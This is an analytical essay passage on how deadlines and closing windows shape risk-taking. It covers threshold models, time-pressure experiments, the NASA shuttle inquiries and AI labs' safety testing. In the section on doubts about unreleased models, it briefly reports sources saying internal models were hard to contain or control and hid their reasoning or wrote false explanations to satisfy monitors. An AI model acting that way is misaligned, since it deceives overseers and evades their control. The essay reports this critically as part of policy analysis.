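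*Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (De Courson and Nettle, 2021) builds the threshold into a model of crime. In each round, simulated people can work alone, cooperate with others for a modest profit, or try to steal what a cooperating group has produced. By default, a theft succeeds two times in three and gains 5 units, while a failed theft loses 10, so stealing gains nothing on average. People well above the threshold do better by cooperating, if they can trust others. For those below it, stealing is the best choice because a successful theft is the quickest way back above the threshold.

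Harsher punishment barely changes this. If a failed theft costs 20 units instead of 10, thieves lose more than 3 units per attempt on average, but stealing is still the best choice for someone who will otherwise stay below the threshold. Raising the chance of punishment works slightly better. The prospect of recovery can matter much more. When people's fortunes change a great deal from one round to the next, they have to be in far deeper trouble before stealing becomes worthwhile, because they lose less by missing one window when another may open.

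In the model, if about a tenth of the population or more steals in the first round, trust collapses, cooperation stops, and the whole population stays at its starting level of wealth. A gamble that is rational for the person who takes it can therefore be very bad for everyone else.

### When a threshold justifies the gamble

A gamble to reach a threshold is justified if the threshold is real, the safe course will miss it, and the gamble's worst outcome is no worse than missing it. If the safe course might reach the threshold, the gamble has to offer a better chance of reaching it.

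People can mistake a strong wish for a threshold. Houston and Rosenström object to the idea that decision-makers should take risks whenever they are far from something they want. A bird that falls short dies, but most people who fall short of a goal still have something worth keeping. Coming second to superintelligence might be a true threshold if the winner could permanently shut out everyone else. If the loser would be poorer and less secure but could still recover, a near miss is better than a bad defeat, and the case for gambling weakens.

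The claim that the safe course will fail is a forecast, and people who feel desperate may not be good judges of it. Advocates of desperate plans in AI safety, for instance, rely on the forecast that ordinary research will not succeed in time.

The gamble's worst outcome makes this reasoning hardest to apply to AI. The debtor, the bird and the losing hockey team can ignore how badly a gamble might go because they already count the worst result as failure. A hypothetical AI company will go bankrupt unless its next model reaches a certain standard by December. Its careful plan has a 16% chance of success and its rushed plan 31%, the same odds as for the bird that needs 10 units. But the rushed plan also carries a 5% chance of a catastrophe that harms millions of people.

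If the founders think only about the company, they should rush. They lose the company in a catastrophe just as they would in a bankruptcy, and the rushed plan almost doubles their chance of keeping it.

Now count the consequences for everyone. Let the company's success be worth 100, a catastrophe 0, and bankruptcy 90, because other companies would soon provide most of what this one had promised. The careful plan is worth

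0.16 × 100 + 0.84 × 90 = 91.6

and the rushed plan is worth

0.31 × 100 + 0.64 × 90 + 0.05 × 0 = 88.6

Without the risk of catastrophe, the rushed plan would be the better choice, with a value of 93.1. But it gains only 1.5 points by making success more likely, so a catastrophe risk of about 1.7% would cancel the benefit.

The loss from missing the window, L, is 10% here. If it were 100%, missing the window would score 0, the same as bankruptcy, and the rushed plan would win by 31 to 16. It would win by the same margin even if the chance of catastrophe were 50%, because the calculation would no longer distinguish a catastrophe from an ordinary failure. So someone who believes that nothing else would matter if a rival won has no reason, within that argument, to ask how dangerous the gamble is.

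### Leaders and challengers

The same deadline can make it rational for one competitor to play safe and another to gamble. Suppose the leader needs 8 units to stay ahead, the challenger needs 10 to catch up, and both have the same safe and risky options as the bird. The leader should play safe, because that gives it an 84% chance of reaching its target, compared with 50% if it gambles. The challenger should gamble, which raises its chance from 16% to 31%.

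The same pattern appears when two gamblers play against each other. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* describes an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own, where the disadvantaged player bets boldly and the favoured player bets timidly. Similarly, in the last minutes of a football match, the team in front wastes time, while the team behind may send its goalkeeper forward. An earlier deadline also helps the leader at the challenger's expense.

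So an American official who believes the United States is ahead of China, and will still be ahead when it matters, cannot use the deadline to justify a gamble. Extra variance mostly gives a leader more ways to lose. A Chinese company that expects to finish behind has a better reason to bet on an unproven method, but only if the worst outcome is no worse than losing the race. If the bet could cause a catastrophe that kills people in both countries, the argument for it fails for the same reason as the bankrupt company's.

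The leader might reply that its lead is shrinking. That is a serious answer, because the case for gambling depends on the position each side can expect at the deadline, just as the bird's choice depends on its expected reserves at dusk. A country that is ahead today but will be behind by the deadline is in the challenger's position. Its leaders then have to show that the lead will disappear by the deadline and that the gamble would do more to preserve it than steady work. Parrack's estimates put the American lead at months in research but years in computing power, which could support a forecast that the lead will disappear or that it will last.

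A challenger that believes coming second means permanent defeat has reason to take risks that could hurt both sides, and threats of punishment may do as little to deter it as they do to deter De Courson and Nettle's thieves. A leader might deter it better with a credible assurance that the loser could still prosper, because the challenger would then have something to lose.

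## What experiments show about people short of time or means

For four decades, psychologists and economists have tested how people behave when time or money runs short, which may differ from the best strategy mathematicians can work out for a debtor, a hungry bird or a losing hockey team under a deadline. They have rushed volunteers, put expiry dates on small jobs and made comfortable people feel poor. Their experiments can help to distinguish between the reasons why house buyers might sign early.

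### The pull of a task that is about to expire

*The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, 2018) tested whether people would choose a task with a smaller reward merely because it was about to expire. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, describes one of the five experiments that Zhu ran with two colleagues. The researchers offered 124 people a choice between writing two product reviews, one for a reward of three small chocolates and the other for five. Participants believed that a computer had assigned the rewards at random. Some also learned that they had 10 minutes to finish the three-chocolate review and 24 hours to finish the five-chocolate one.

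Among people who saw this deadline, 31.3% chose the three chocolates, compared with 13.3% of those who did not see it, according to the marketing newsletter Why We Buy. Those percentages match 20 of 64 people and 8 of 60. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be from about 4 to 32 percentage points. More than two-thirds of the people facing the deadline still took the better-paid task.

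Doing the urgent task first is often sensible, because it may be easier, its reward may come sooner, or there may be time for the important task afterwards. Zhu designed the experiments to rule out these reasons, and some people still chose the urgent task, including when the reward was money. Ercolano (2018), in *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines*, reports that the effect was stronger in people who generally felt busy and weaker when the researchers reminded people of the rewards as they chose. So the hurried participants probably still preferred the bigger reward but were thinking about the deadline.

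Independent replications would make the mere urgency effect more convincing. The open-science network FORRT keeps a register of attempts to replicate findings from the *Journal of Consumer Research*, which published Zhu's paper. In August 2026 the register covered 38 findings, but not this one. Of those, 24 had failed to replicate, 7 had produced mixed results and 7 had held up. These figures probably understate how reliable the rest of the journal is, because researchers may prefer to retest findings they already doubt. Even so, five experiments by one team are weak evidence for claims about how leaders set priorities.

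Some related evidence makes the effect more plausible. *Task completion without commitment* describes an experiment in which people could choose when to do a tedious task. They had a strong tendency to finish it immediately, even when that took more effort. The researchers had expected them to procrastinate, as people usually had in earlier experiments of this kind.

Outside the laboratory, people can also treat a deadline as information about how urgent a decision is. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Save More Today or Tomorrow*, studied 5,196 people making real decisions about their savings. When an offer let people choose between saving more now and saving more later, they took it as a sign that saving was not urgent, and they saved less. This inference is reasonable, since an adviser who thought saving was urgent would be unlikely to suggest waiting. Zhu's participants had no reason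 to infer urgency from a deadline, because they knew exactly what each task paid.

People can also feel pressed without being short of time. In an experiment on planning routes with maps, researchers separately gave people less time, made them wait, and told them the task was urgent. *How much time to figure out how to get where* reports that only the urgent messages made people feel more pressed and stressed. The effects on performance were confusing, and the researchers want the study repeated before anyone relies on it. If the result holds, a chief executive who keeps telling staff that a race is nearly lost could strain them more than a shorter schedule would.

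Distant deadlines cause a different error. Ercolano describes another set of experiments by Zhu, in which people judged a task to be harder when its deadline was further away, although the date had nothing to do with the work. They committed more time and money to it, and Zhu thinks the apparent difficulty can also lead people to postpone it or give up. The effect was clear in retirement planning, but weaker for well-defined tasks and for people with relevant experience. Preparing for superintelligence is at least as vague a task as planning for retirement, and nobody has experience of it.

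If these attention effects carry over to AI companies, managers would pay more attention to a product launch with a date than to safety research without one. They could neglect the research without deciding that the risk was acceptable.

### Gambling against the clock

Paying too much attention to a deadline does not necessarily make someone more willing to gamble. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011), in *Tempus Fugit*, tested willingness to gamble directly with 176 students in Amsterdam. About half had four seconds for each decision and took roughly two and a half, while the others had a minute and took about six seconds. A typical choice was between a certain €10 and an even chance of €20 or nothing, and students knew that one of their decisions might count for real money.

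Time pressure barely changed how often students gambled for a gain, but it made them more cautious when they chose between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) reported the same pattern in the published version of the study, which added a second experiment.

*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Some had to answer within 7 seconds, and others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before they could answer. Compared with those who had to wait, people under time pressure took fewer risks when they stood to gain money and more risks when they stood to lose it.

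| Experiment | Time to decide | Gambled for a gain | Gambled to avoid a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kocher and colleagues | Up to a minute | 26% | 53% |
| Kocher and colleagues | Up to 4 seconds | 28% | 40% |
| Kirchler and colleagues | After a compulsory wait | 67% | 46% |
| Kirchler and colleagues | Up to 7 seconds | 61% | 53% |

The teams found different levels of risk-taking partly because they offered different bets. In most of Kirchler and colleagues' bets, gambling was the better choice on average for gains and the worse choice for losses. Their hurried participants gambled less for gains and more over losses, so they chose worse in both cases.

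The two teams also used different comparison groups for hurried people. In their largest experiment, Kirchler and colleagues added a group who could answer whenever they liked. When facing losses, these people gambled 45% of the time, as did those with a 7-second limit. People who had to wait 20 seconds gambled about 40% of the time. So the time limit had made no difference, and the compulsory wait had made people more careful. An organisation that lets its managers decide at their own pace may not get much more thought from them than if it hurried them.

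Kocher and colleagues found a larger effect in choices that mixed gains and losses. In one, students could either lose between €11 and €14 for certain or take a bet with an 85% chance of losing €17 and a 15% chance of winning €8. The bet was worse on average, but only the bet offered a chance of a gain. Across three such choices, unhurried students took the bet 28% of the time and hurried students took it 47% of the time.

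When the safe option was a small certain gain, the hurried students chose it 59% of the time, compared with 47% for unhurried students. For example, they might take a sure €2 to €4 over a bet with a 75% chance of winning €8 and a 25% chance of losing €6. The bet was worth €1.80 more on average.

Kocher and colleagues suggest that people short of time fall back on asking how likely they are to end up above zero. A debtor who needs a minimum sum reasons in a similar way, but the students faced no special harm from ending up below zero. Whether they lost €11, lost €17 or won €8, only the amount mattered, so the averages would have been a better guide.

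This finding suggests that if an adviser presents a closing window as a choice between certain defeat and an outside chance of victory, people who must answer quickly may favour the outside chance more than they would after some thought. They may be too cautious if the adviser describes the same choice as a secure position that a gamble could spoil. But Kirchler and colleagues found no difference between hurried people and those who had to wait in one set of mixed gambles, so the effect may depend on the particular bets or on the very short time limit.

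When students were not under time pressure, showing each option's average value on the screen cut the share who took the bad bet from 28% to 10%. Under time pressure, the share fell only from 47% to 41%, but the sample was too small to establish that the information helped hurried people less.

### Bolder, or just making more mistakes?

According to the 2022 meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, most tests of risk taking are built so that a person who answers at random will accept many bad gambles and appear risk seeking. The paper warns that researchers often mistake these random answers for a preference for risk.

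*Under Pressure*, a paper on a small brain-imaging experiment, reports that urgency raised the share of losing gambles that people accepted from 13% to 17% and lowered the share of favourable ones from 76% to 68%. Urgency hardly affected choices about gambles that were neither good nor bad on average. It made participants worse at telling good bets from bad ones, but did not seem to make them fonder of risk.

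Researchers also have to decide what to do with people who fail to answer in time. Kocher and colleagues lost only a few participants in most of their tests, but 20 of the 176 missed the deadline in a longer task with seven choices. The people who remain may be unusually quick or calm. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* shows that ignoring such dropouts can greatly change conclusions about how people perform under time pressure. Real organisations could see a similar effect if careful people leave a hurried project, but the experiment does not test that.

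Time pressure does not consistently make people either more reckless or more cautious. The broadest summary of this research, *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences* (Belli, 2024), combined 213 results from 83 papers, covering 65,574 people. Time pressure increased risk taking in 38.5% of the results (about 82) and reduced it in 61.5% (about 131).

Belli found that differences in experimental setting explain much of the conflict between studies. Time pressure made people more cautious when outcomes were presented as losses, which agrees with Kocher and colleagues but not with Kirchler and colleagues. It also made people more cautious when they read a description of a risk instead of learning about it through experience. Wegier and Spaniol (2021) had seen this contrast in two experiments, where time pressure reduced gambling over losses when people read the odds but had no effect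 when they learned the odds by trying the gambles.

People know about AI catastrophe only from descriptions, so if these results apply at all, they suggest that time pressure would make people more wary of it. Belli's results also suggest caution, since people took less risk when the time limit was ambiguous than when it was objective. Mathematically, however, not knowing when a window will close can justify taking more risk. These were also brief tasks, and an ambiguous time limit in an experiment is very different from not knowing when China will catch up.

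### Scarcity and its replications

In 2012 Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir argued in *Some Consequences of Having Too Little* that shortage itself changes how people think. People short of money or time concentrate on the need in front of them and neglect everything else. In one experiment, students played a version of a television quiz with either plenty of time for each round or very little. Some could borrow seconds from later rounds, losing two for each one borrowed. Players with little time borrowed more, and they did better when they could not borrow.

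Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir later repeated all five of the paper's experiments with larger samples. The result on borrowing held up, but a result suggesting that scarcity tires people mentally did not. Postponing maintenance or documentation to meet this month's deadline resembles borrowing from later rounds, although a quiz is weak evidence about companies.

Much of the research that built on the 2012 paper has replicated poorly. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) started with 198 papers that cited it, picked out the ones they could repeat online, and ran 20 replications, each with two and a half times as many people as the original. Only four produced a statistically significant result. The effect was smaller than in the original in 80% of the replications, and in 30% it pointed the other way.

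O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2022) corrected their audit in *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review*, acknowledging that two of the 20 findings had not been significant in the original studies. They also withdrew and reran one replication because its materials differed from the original's, and fixed some analysis errors, which barely changed the estimates. Shah and other scarcity researchers, who had spotted the errors, objected to the whole audit in a letter, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). They have a point that an online study in which people imagine being poor does not test the effects of actual poverty. O'Donnell and colleagues had said much the same about their own method.

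In a famous study, researchers in a New Jersey shopping mall asked people to imagine paying for either a $300 or a $3,000 car repair, then gave them an intelligence test. Poorer people who imagined the expensive repair scored lower, by the equivalent of 13 or 14 IQ points. Collins, who had long thought the effect far too large to be true, notes in *Replicating scarcity* (2022) that the audit's replication of one version found no significant effect.

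In three of the four successful replications, researchers prompted people to think about a shortage of money and then asked them to make financial decisions. In one, people who imagined a sudden loss of income gave less weight to the distant future. This effect could lead someone to undervalue a long programme of safety work, but the finding doesn't show that they would take a bigger gamble to escape the shortage.

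Real shortages provide a better test. In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (2016), Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang surveyed low-income American households, randomly assigning each to answer just before or just after payday. People surveyed before payday had less cash and were more eager to get money soon, but they took the same amount of risk as the others and did just as well on cognitive tests. This is fairly strong evidence that a short, familiar shortage of cash has little effect on risk taking. The finding may not apply as well to someone facing eviction, because most of these people knew their wages were coming.

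### Experiments with a threshold

If the theory of need thresholds is right, an average over all poor people could show no effect of poverty on risk-taking, because caution in some would cancel boldness in others. In a survey in Britain and France, De Courson and colleagues found that people who felt poor varied more in their willingness to gamble than people who felt comfortable, as the theory predicts. The survey could not show that crossing a threshold had changed anyone's willingness to gamble.

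*Desperation and Inequality Increase Stealing* (2023), by Setareh Radkani and colleagues, reports four experiments based on De Courson and Nettle's crime model, with about 1,000 British and American adults. Players were penalized if they ended a round below a threshold of resources. Those who had fallen below it stole more, even when stealing lost them points on average. Having more such players in a group also reduced trust, because people who had been robbed stopped cooperating.

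Harsher penalties deterred the players somewhat more than the model had implied, which is slightly encouraging for governments that want to deter a desperate rival. The experiments are good evidence that people adjust to a threshold when someone explains the rules and shows them their position, but that seldom happens in real life.

### Birds, weightlifters and the last race

The best-known evidence that animals follow the energy-budget rule comes from juncos, small North American songbirds. In experiments from 1980 onwards, Thomas Caraco and colleagues let them choose between a fixed number of seeds and a varying number with the same average. Birds getting enough food to meet their needs preferred the fixed number, and birds falling behind preferred to gamble. In a later experiment, Caraco's team changed only the temperature. The birds avoided the gamble at 19°C and took it at 1°C, when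 they needed more energy to keep warm.

Those experiments used few birds, and other species have not followed the rule reliably. In their review of the field, *Triumphs and Trials of the Risk Paradigm* (2013), Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden concluded that the evidence did not support the rule as a general account of how animals choose. Animals in such tests commonly avoid variable amounts of food but prefer variable delays in getting it, which the rule does not explain. The junco results are striking, but they are weak evidence about people.

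Weightlifting offers evidence from professionals with a lot to gain. Lifters must announce the weight they will attempt, so Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero could separate the risk each lifter chose from how well the lift went. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), they found that lifters just behind the leaders took more risk than either the leaders or those far down the ranking, as the arithmetic of thresholds predicts.

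Genakos and Pagliero also found that lifters near the top performed worse than expected, although they had the most to win. A close challenger may therefore choose a riskier plan when it is least able to carry it out. AI companies a few months apart look more like those lifters than like competitors with little chance of winning, but a company's failed plan could harm its rivals, unlike a failed lift.

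Racetrack betting is a poor basis for claims about national leaders. Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers examined millions of horse starts in the United States and found little sign that people bet more heavily on outsiders in the last race of the day. Several earlier studies had found such an effect, and the usual explanation, which is still popular, was that losing gamblers wanted to break even before going home.

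### From volunteers to boards and governments

These patterns persist when large sums of money are at stake. Thierry Post and colleagues studied 151 contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal*, where prizes could reach millions of euros. Contestants became much more willing to gamble just after bad luck. One Dutch contestant, who had started with a chance at a fortune, turned down a guaranteed €6,000 for an even chance of €10,000 or €10, and went home with €10. He had no debt to pay, and his only threshold was the prize he had once expected.

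Findings about shortages of time are harder to extend to larger decisions than findings about shortages of money. A government considering its AI strategy has months, and we can learn almost nothing about decisions of that length from experiments that give people four seconds. Those experiments may apply better to the last hours of a negotiation, or to a night when a company learns that a rival will release a model in the morning. The effects on attention could matter over longer periods, because busy leaders decide every day what to look at, but these effects have been replicated the least.

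Unlike the volunteers in these experiments, boards and cabinets have staff who can calculate, lawyers who can object, and records of what happened last time. But they mostly risk other people's money and lives. The experiments don't measure how much risk leaders will accept when strangers bear the losses, and they may understate it, because volunteers bear the losses from their own bad bets.

A board could easily try two remedies from the experiments. Zhu's participants chose better when they were shown the payoffs as they decided, and Kirchler and colleagues made people more careful by having them wait. A board could require a one-page estimate of the risk and likely benefit at the meeting where it considers a launch, then wait overnight before deciding, since a window that will close in months leaves time for that delay.

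Thresholds are more worrying than haste. Radkani's players stole to stay above a threshold the researchers had invented, and the Dutch contestant gambled to get back to a sum he had never owned. If leaders tell their staff and voters that second place in AI would be total failure, they may create such a threshold.

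## What schedule pressure does inside organisations

An institution can take a bigger risk to meet a deadline without anyone in it becoming bolder. The deadline can weaken its rules about who must prove what before a launch, which problems engineers must fix first, and how much testing is enough. Managers who believe that a date cannot move may ask doubters to prove that a launch is dangerous instead of asking engineers to prove that it is safe. They may also reclassify warnings as routine and cut back on tests. Official investigators documented much of this at NASA after it lost two space shuttles.

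### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the previous night's argument over whether to launch.

The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight more soot than ever had blown past the first ring. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, told NASA in a teleconference that it should not launch below 53°F.

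Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, rejected the Thiokol engineers' reasoning. He later testified that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that the rule might prevent NASA from launching until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers kept objecting. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision to recommend launching.

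Lund told the Rogers Commission that NASA had always made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly, but that night, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Thiokol couldn't prove it. One flight at 75°F had also leaked soot, though less of it, and when NASA asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concerns, he had no numbers. Because the evidence was too thin to prove either safety or danger, reversing the burden of proof was enough to change the decision from not launching to launching. Nobody had to change their estimate of the risk or become more willing to take it.

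The deadline gave little reason to take that risk. In a first call that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested delaying the launch until around noon or later the next day. A delay of hours, or even a few days, would have done very little harm, so L and the break-even risk were both tiny. Mulloy reasonably objected that a permanent 53°F rule could stop winter launches, but NASA could have postponed this launch and argued about the rule afterwards.

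The warnings had stopped influencing launch decisions long before that night. In July 1985, after damage to the seals on an earlier flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint, the waivers or Thiokol's objections. The launch director said afterwards that he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

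The Rogers Commission blamed that night's reversal on Thiokol's wish to please a major customer, and on managers at NASA's Marshall centre who kept problems to themselves. It questioned everyone who had a key role in the decision and found no outside pressure to launch. It also found that NASA's safety programme had become ineffective since the Moon landings, which is a separate problem from haste.

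A different chapter of the Commission's report covers the schedule. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. The Commission concluded cautiously that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". But the chapter includes an example of a rapid schedule keeping information out of a review. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so the review was over before anyone discovered damaged O-rings in that shuttle's boosters.

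The Commission also examined a deadline set by a real closing window. NASA planned to launch two spacecraft towards Jupiter in May 1986, and missing the date meant waiting a year for the planets to line up again. Each would ride in a shuttle's cargo bay with Centaur, a booster full of volatile fuel. To save time, NASA granted several safety waivers and left out improvements planned for the military version. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million to add those improvements. Nobody knows whether the safety panel would have let the flights go ahead, but NASA had already lowered the standard of protection for the crews to avoid a one-year delay.

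### Columbia

Seventeen years later, Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, again killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank had hit the left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) devotes part of a chapter to a date more than a year after that flight.

The International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA needed to regain the trust of the White House and Congress. In 2001 it set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, a section of the station. The date was realistic when managers chose it, but delays used up the spare time until NASA needed ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. One employee told the Board that they didn't understand why the date was so important, and wondered whether missing it would mean the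 end of NASA. In the terms used earlier, nobody had told the staff L, although they knew the deadline.

During a shuttle launch in October 2002, the fuel tank shed a chunk of foam about a foot long. Under NASA's design rules the tank should shed no debris, and the agency's photo analysts wanted to call this an "in-flight anomaly". That label would have required NASA to solve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. Managers had used it for every earlier loss they knew of from the same part of the tank. This time they called it an "action", which let them launch again before finding the cause. The action was due after the next launch, and managers then let the due date slip until after Columbia's flight as well.

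At the next readiness review, NASA's safety office put the chance of losing foam from that spot again at 1%. The Board later counted seven losses in 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%. Managers also took reassurance from foam never having caused a disaster. This was weak evidence, because NASA knew of four losses from that spot at the time, and even if each had carried a one-in-seven chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still have been a 54% chance of all four flights ending safely.

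Meanwhile, to save days, managers reduced the testing of Node 2, cut back structural inspections of the shuttles, and planned for staff to work through the holidays. These steps did not cause the foam strike, but they show what managers sacrificed to meet the deadline. The sacrifices were probably for nothing, because by December 2002 managers themselves expected Node 2 to launch one or two months late, yet they kept the target.

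After Columbia's launch, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers declined to get them. The engineers had to estimate the damage with a computer model validated for debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam that hit the wing measured about 1,200 cubic inches. Linda Ham chaired the mission management team, and according to the Board, most of her questions about the strike concerned its implications for the next flight. She wrote in an email that the earlier reasoning for flying with foam loss "was lousy then and still is", although she had not challenged it at the review.

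It is unclear how much of this was due to the schedule. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, many of their staff said there was, and the Board sided with the staff. But its formal finding was only that the deadline "may have begun to influence" decisions, including the one about the October foam. Managers making that decision also faced a second deadline, because the crew aboard the station was nearing its 180-day limit. And NASA had been playing down foam for years. Its staff called it a maintenance issue in 1990 and an accepted risk in 1992, long before anyone had chosen a date for Node 2. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of things that are not supposed to happen the "normalization of deviance".

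The Board held that NASA's culture and structure contributed to the accident as much as the foam did. It listed schedule pressure along with reliance on past success, barriers to communication and an informal chain of command. The deadline probably made an old habit worse at a critical moment, and it gave managers a reason not to reopen the question.

### Deadlines that did no harm

NASA sometimes stopped for safety under the same pressure. In the summer of 2002, with the Node 2 date already fixed, it grounded the whole shuttle fleet after technicians found faults in one shuttle during maintenance. Columbia was then four weeks from its planned launch. On the day before Challenger's last flight, managers called off a launch attempt because of crosswinds. Pilots had a crosswind limit, so nobody had to prove that the wind would cause a crash. The joints had no temperature limit, so the engineers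 had to argue for one that night, during the countdown.

Tight deadlines can also produce excellent work. In 1984 NASA took ten months to conceive, design and fly a mission that brought two stranded satellites back to Earth, and a rushed repair of another satellite succeeded the following year. The Rogers Commission called both resounding successes, but warned that such efforts took people and money from routine work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called schedules essential tools and said that an aggressive one is often the sign of a healthy institution. It asked NASA to keep its deadlines but to check regularly that everyone recognised, understood and accepted any extra risk.

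Cases chosen because they ended in disaster cannot show how often schedule pressure does harm. Of the 113 shuttle missions flown up to and including Columbia's last, 111 came home safely, and investigators never questioned the managers of those 111 flights under oath. If pressure was just as strong before the safe flights, then finding it before the two disasters is little help in estimating how much it raised the risk. The inquiries are much better evidence of how pressure works, because they record people such as Lund explaining how their judgement changed.

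### Shorter tests at OpenAI

No public inquiry has examined an AI company in this way, so most of the evidence comes from journalists and the companies themselves. Several senior people left OpenAI in 2024, including Jan Leike, its head of alignment, who said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". According to Windows Central, OpenAI seemed to dismiss his complaint.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to assess recent models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight people familiar with the work, who described the testing as less thorough than before. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) says OpenAI used to allow months, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says GPT-4, released in 2023,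 got six months. A current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reported. This could be true, since software can run in an afternoon tests that once took a team weeks by hand. But automation helps least with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for, and people need time to find those. To judge the reply, an outsider would need to know how many serious problems testers used to find after the first week.

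Critics also objected that OpenAI had tested "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model, instead of the version it released. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. NASA's engineers extrapolated much further when they applied a model for small debris to a large block of foam. In both cases, a quick test of something similar replaced a slower test of the thing itself, so the result is reliable only if the differences between the two don't matter.

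### A delay at Anthropic

Anthropic faced a similar choice in February 2025, days before the planned release of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that senior safety staff told Amodei the model might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

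The staff offered to work through the night and finish the tests in 72 hours. Amodei refused, telling them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job". They took almost a week and concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late, a delay Amodei called "painful".

Anthropic's staff tried to keep to the scheduled date and the chief executive gave them more time, whereas Thiokol's managers overruled engineers who wanted to wait. The staff's offer resembles what both shuttle inquiries called NASA's "can-do" attitude, which made people reluctant to admit that they could not do something in the time available. Anthropic also had a written threshold that set in advance what level of danger would require stronger safeguards, so staff had a definite question to answer, as NASA's managers did with crosswinds.

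The episode shows that a company can accept a delay under heavy commercial pressure. It is a mild test, because the delay was short and the answer was convenient. Much of the account also comes from Amodei. A harder case would involve tests that went badly and safeguards that needed months of work.

### Doubts about unreleased models

By late 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit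 before safety.

The sources also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If that is right, companies now need to test for longer to learn as much about the risk as they once did.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The shuttle endangered its crew only when it flew, but an AI company can postpone a release and still run the model every day on its own computers, so the delay does not always postpone the risk.

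Mills does not name the employees or say what share of the staff agrees with them, and worried people may be more willing to talk to reporters. Still, Thiokol's engineers could have made the same complaint that executives have lost touch with the danger. If the employees are right, the companies' senior managers may be approving risks they do not understand.

### When a rival moves first

A company's safety rules can also make allowances for competition. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase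 the overall risk of severe harm.

The case for such a clause depends on the kind of danger. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for making a weapon, a second model that does the same adds little danger. But if the danger is that a system escapes human control, each new system adds to the cumulative risk that Häggström warned about, so one company's recklessness does not excuse another's.

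Under the clause, a company also has to judge its rival's safeguards just when it most wants to release its own model. It can see when a competitor releases a model, but it can't easily see how carefully the competitor tested it. If it wrongly assumes the testing was lax, it may weaken its own safeguards in response. Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that safety concerns would delay the company's sale of shares to the public.

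## What closing windows have done between rival states

An AI company that slows down has to trust its competitors not to take advantage, and governments have faced the same problem with rival armies. A government that expects a rival to overtake it can fight while it is still stronger, or wait and accept whatever terms the rival can impose later. The preventive motive is a declining power's reason to fight or gamble now, before its position worsens.

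A government launches a preemptive attack because it thinks an enemy is about to strike and that whoever strikes first will gain an advantage, so both sides can be in a hurry at once. But when the motive is preventive, only the declining side is in a hurry. The rising side would rather keep the peace until it is stronger, and may be sincere when it offers a generous settlement.

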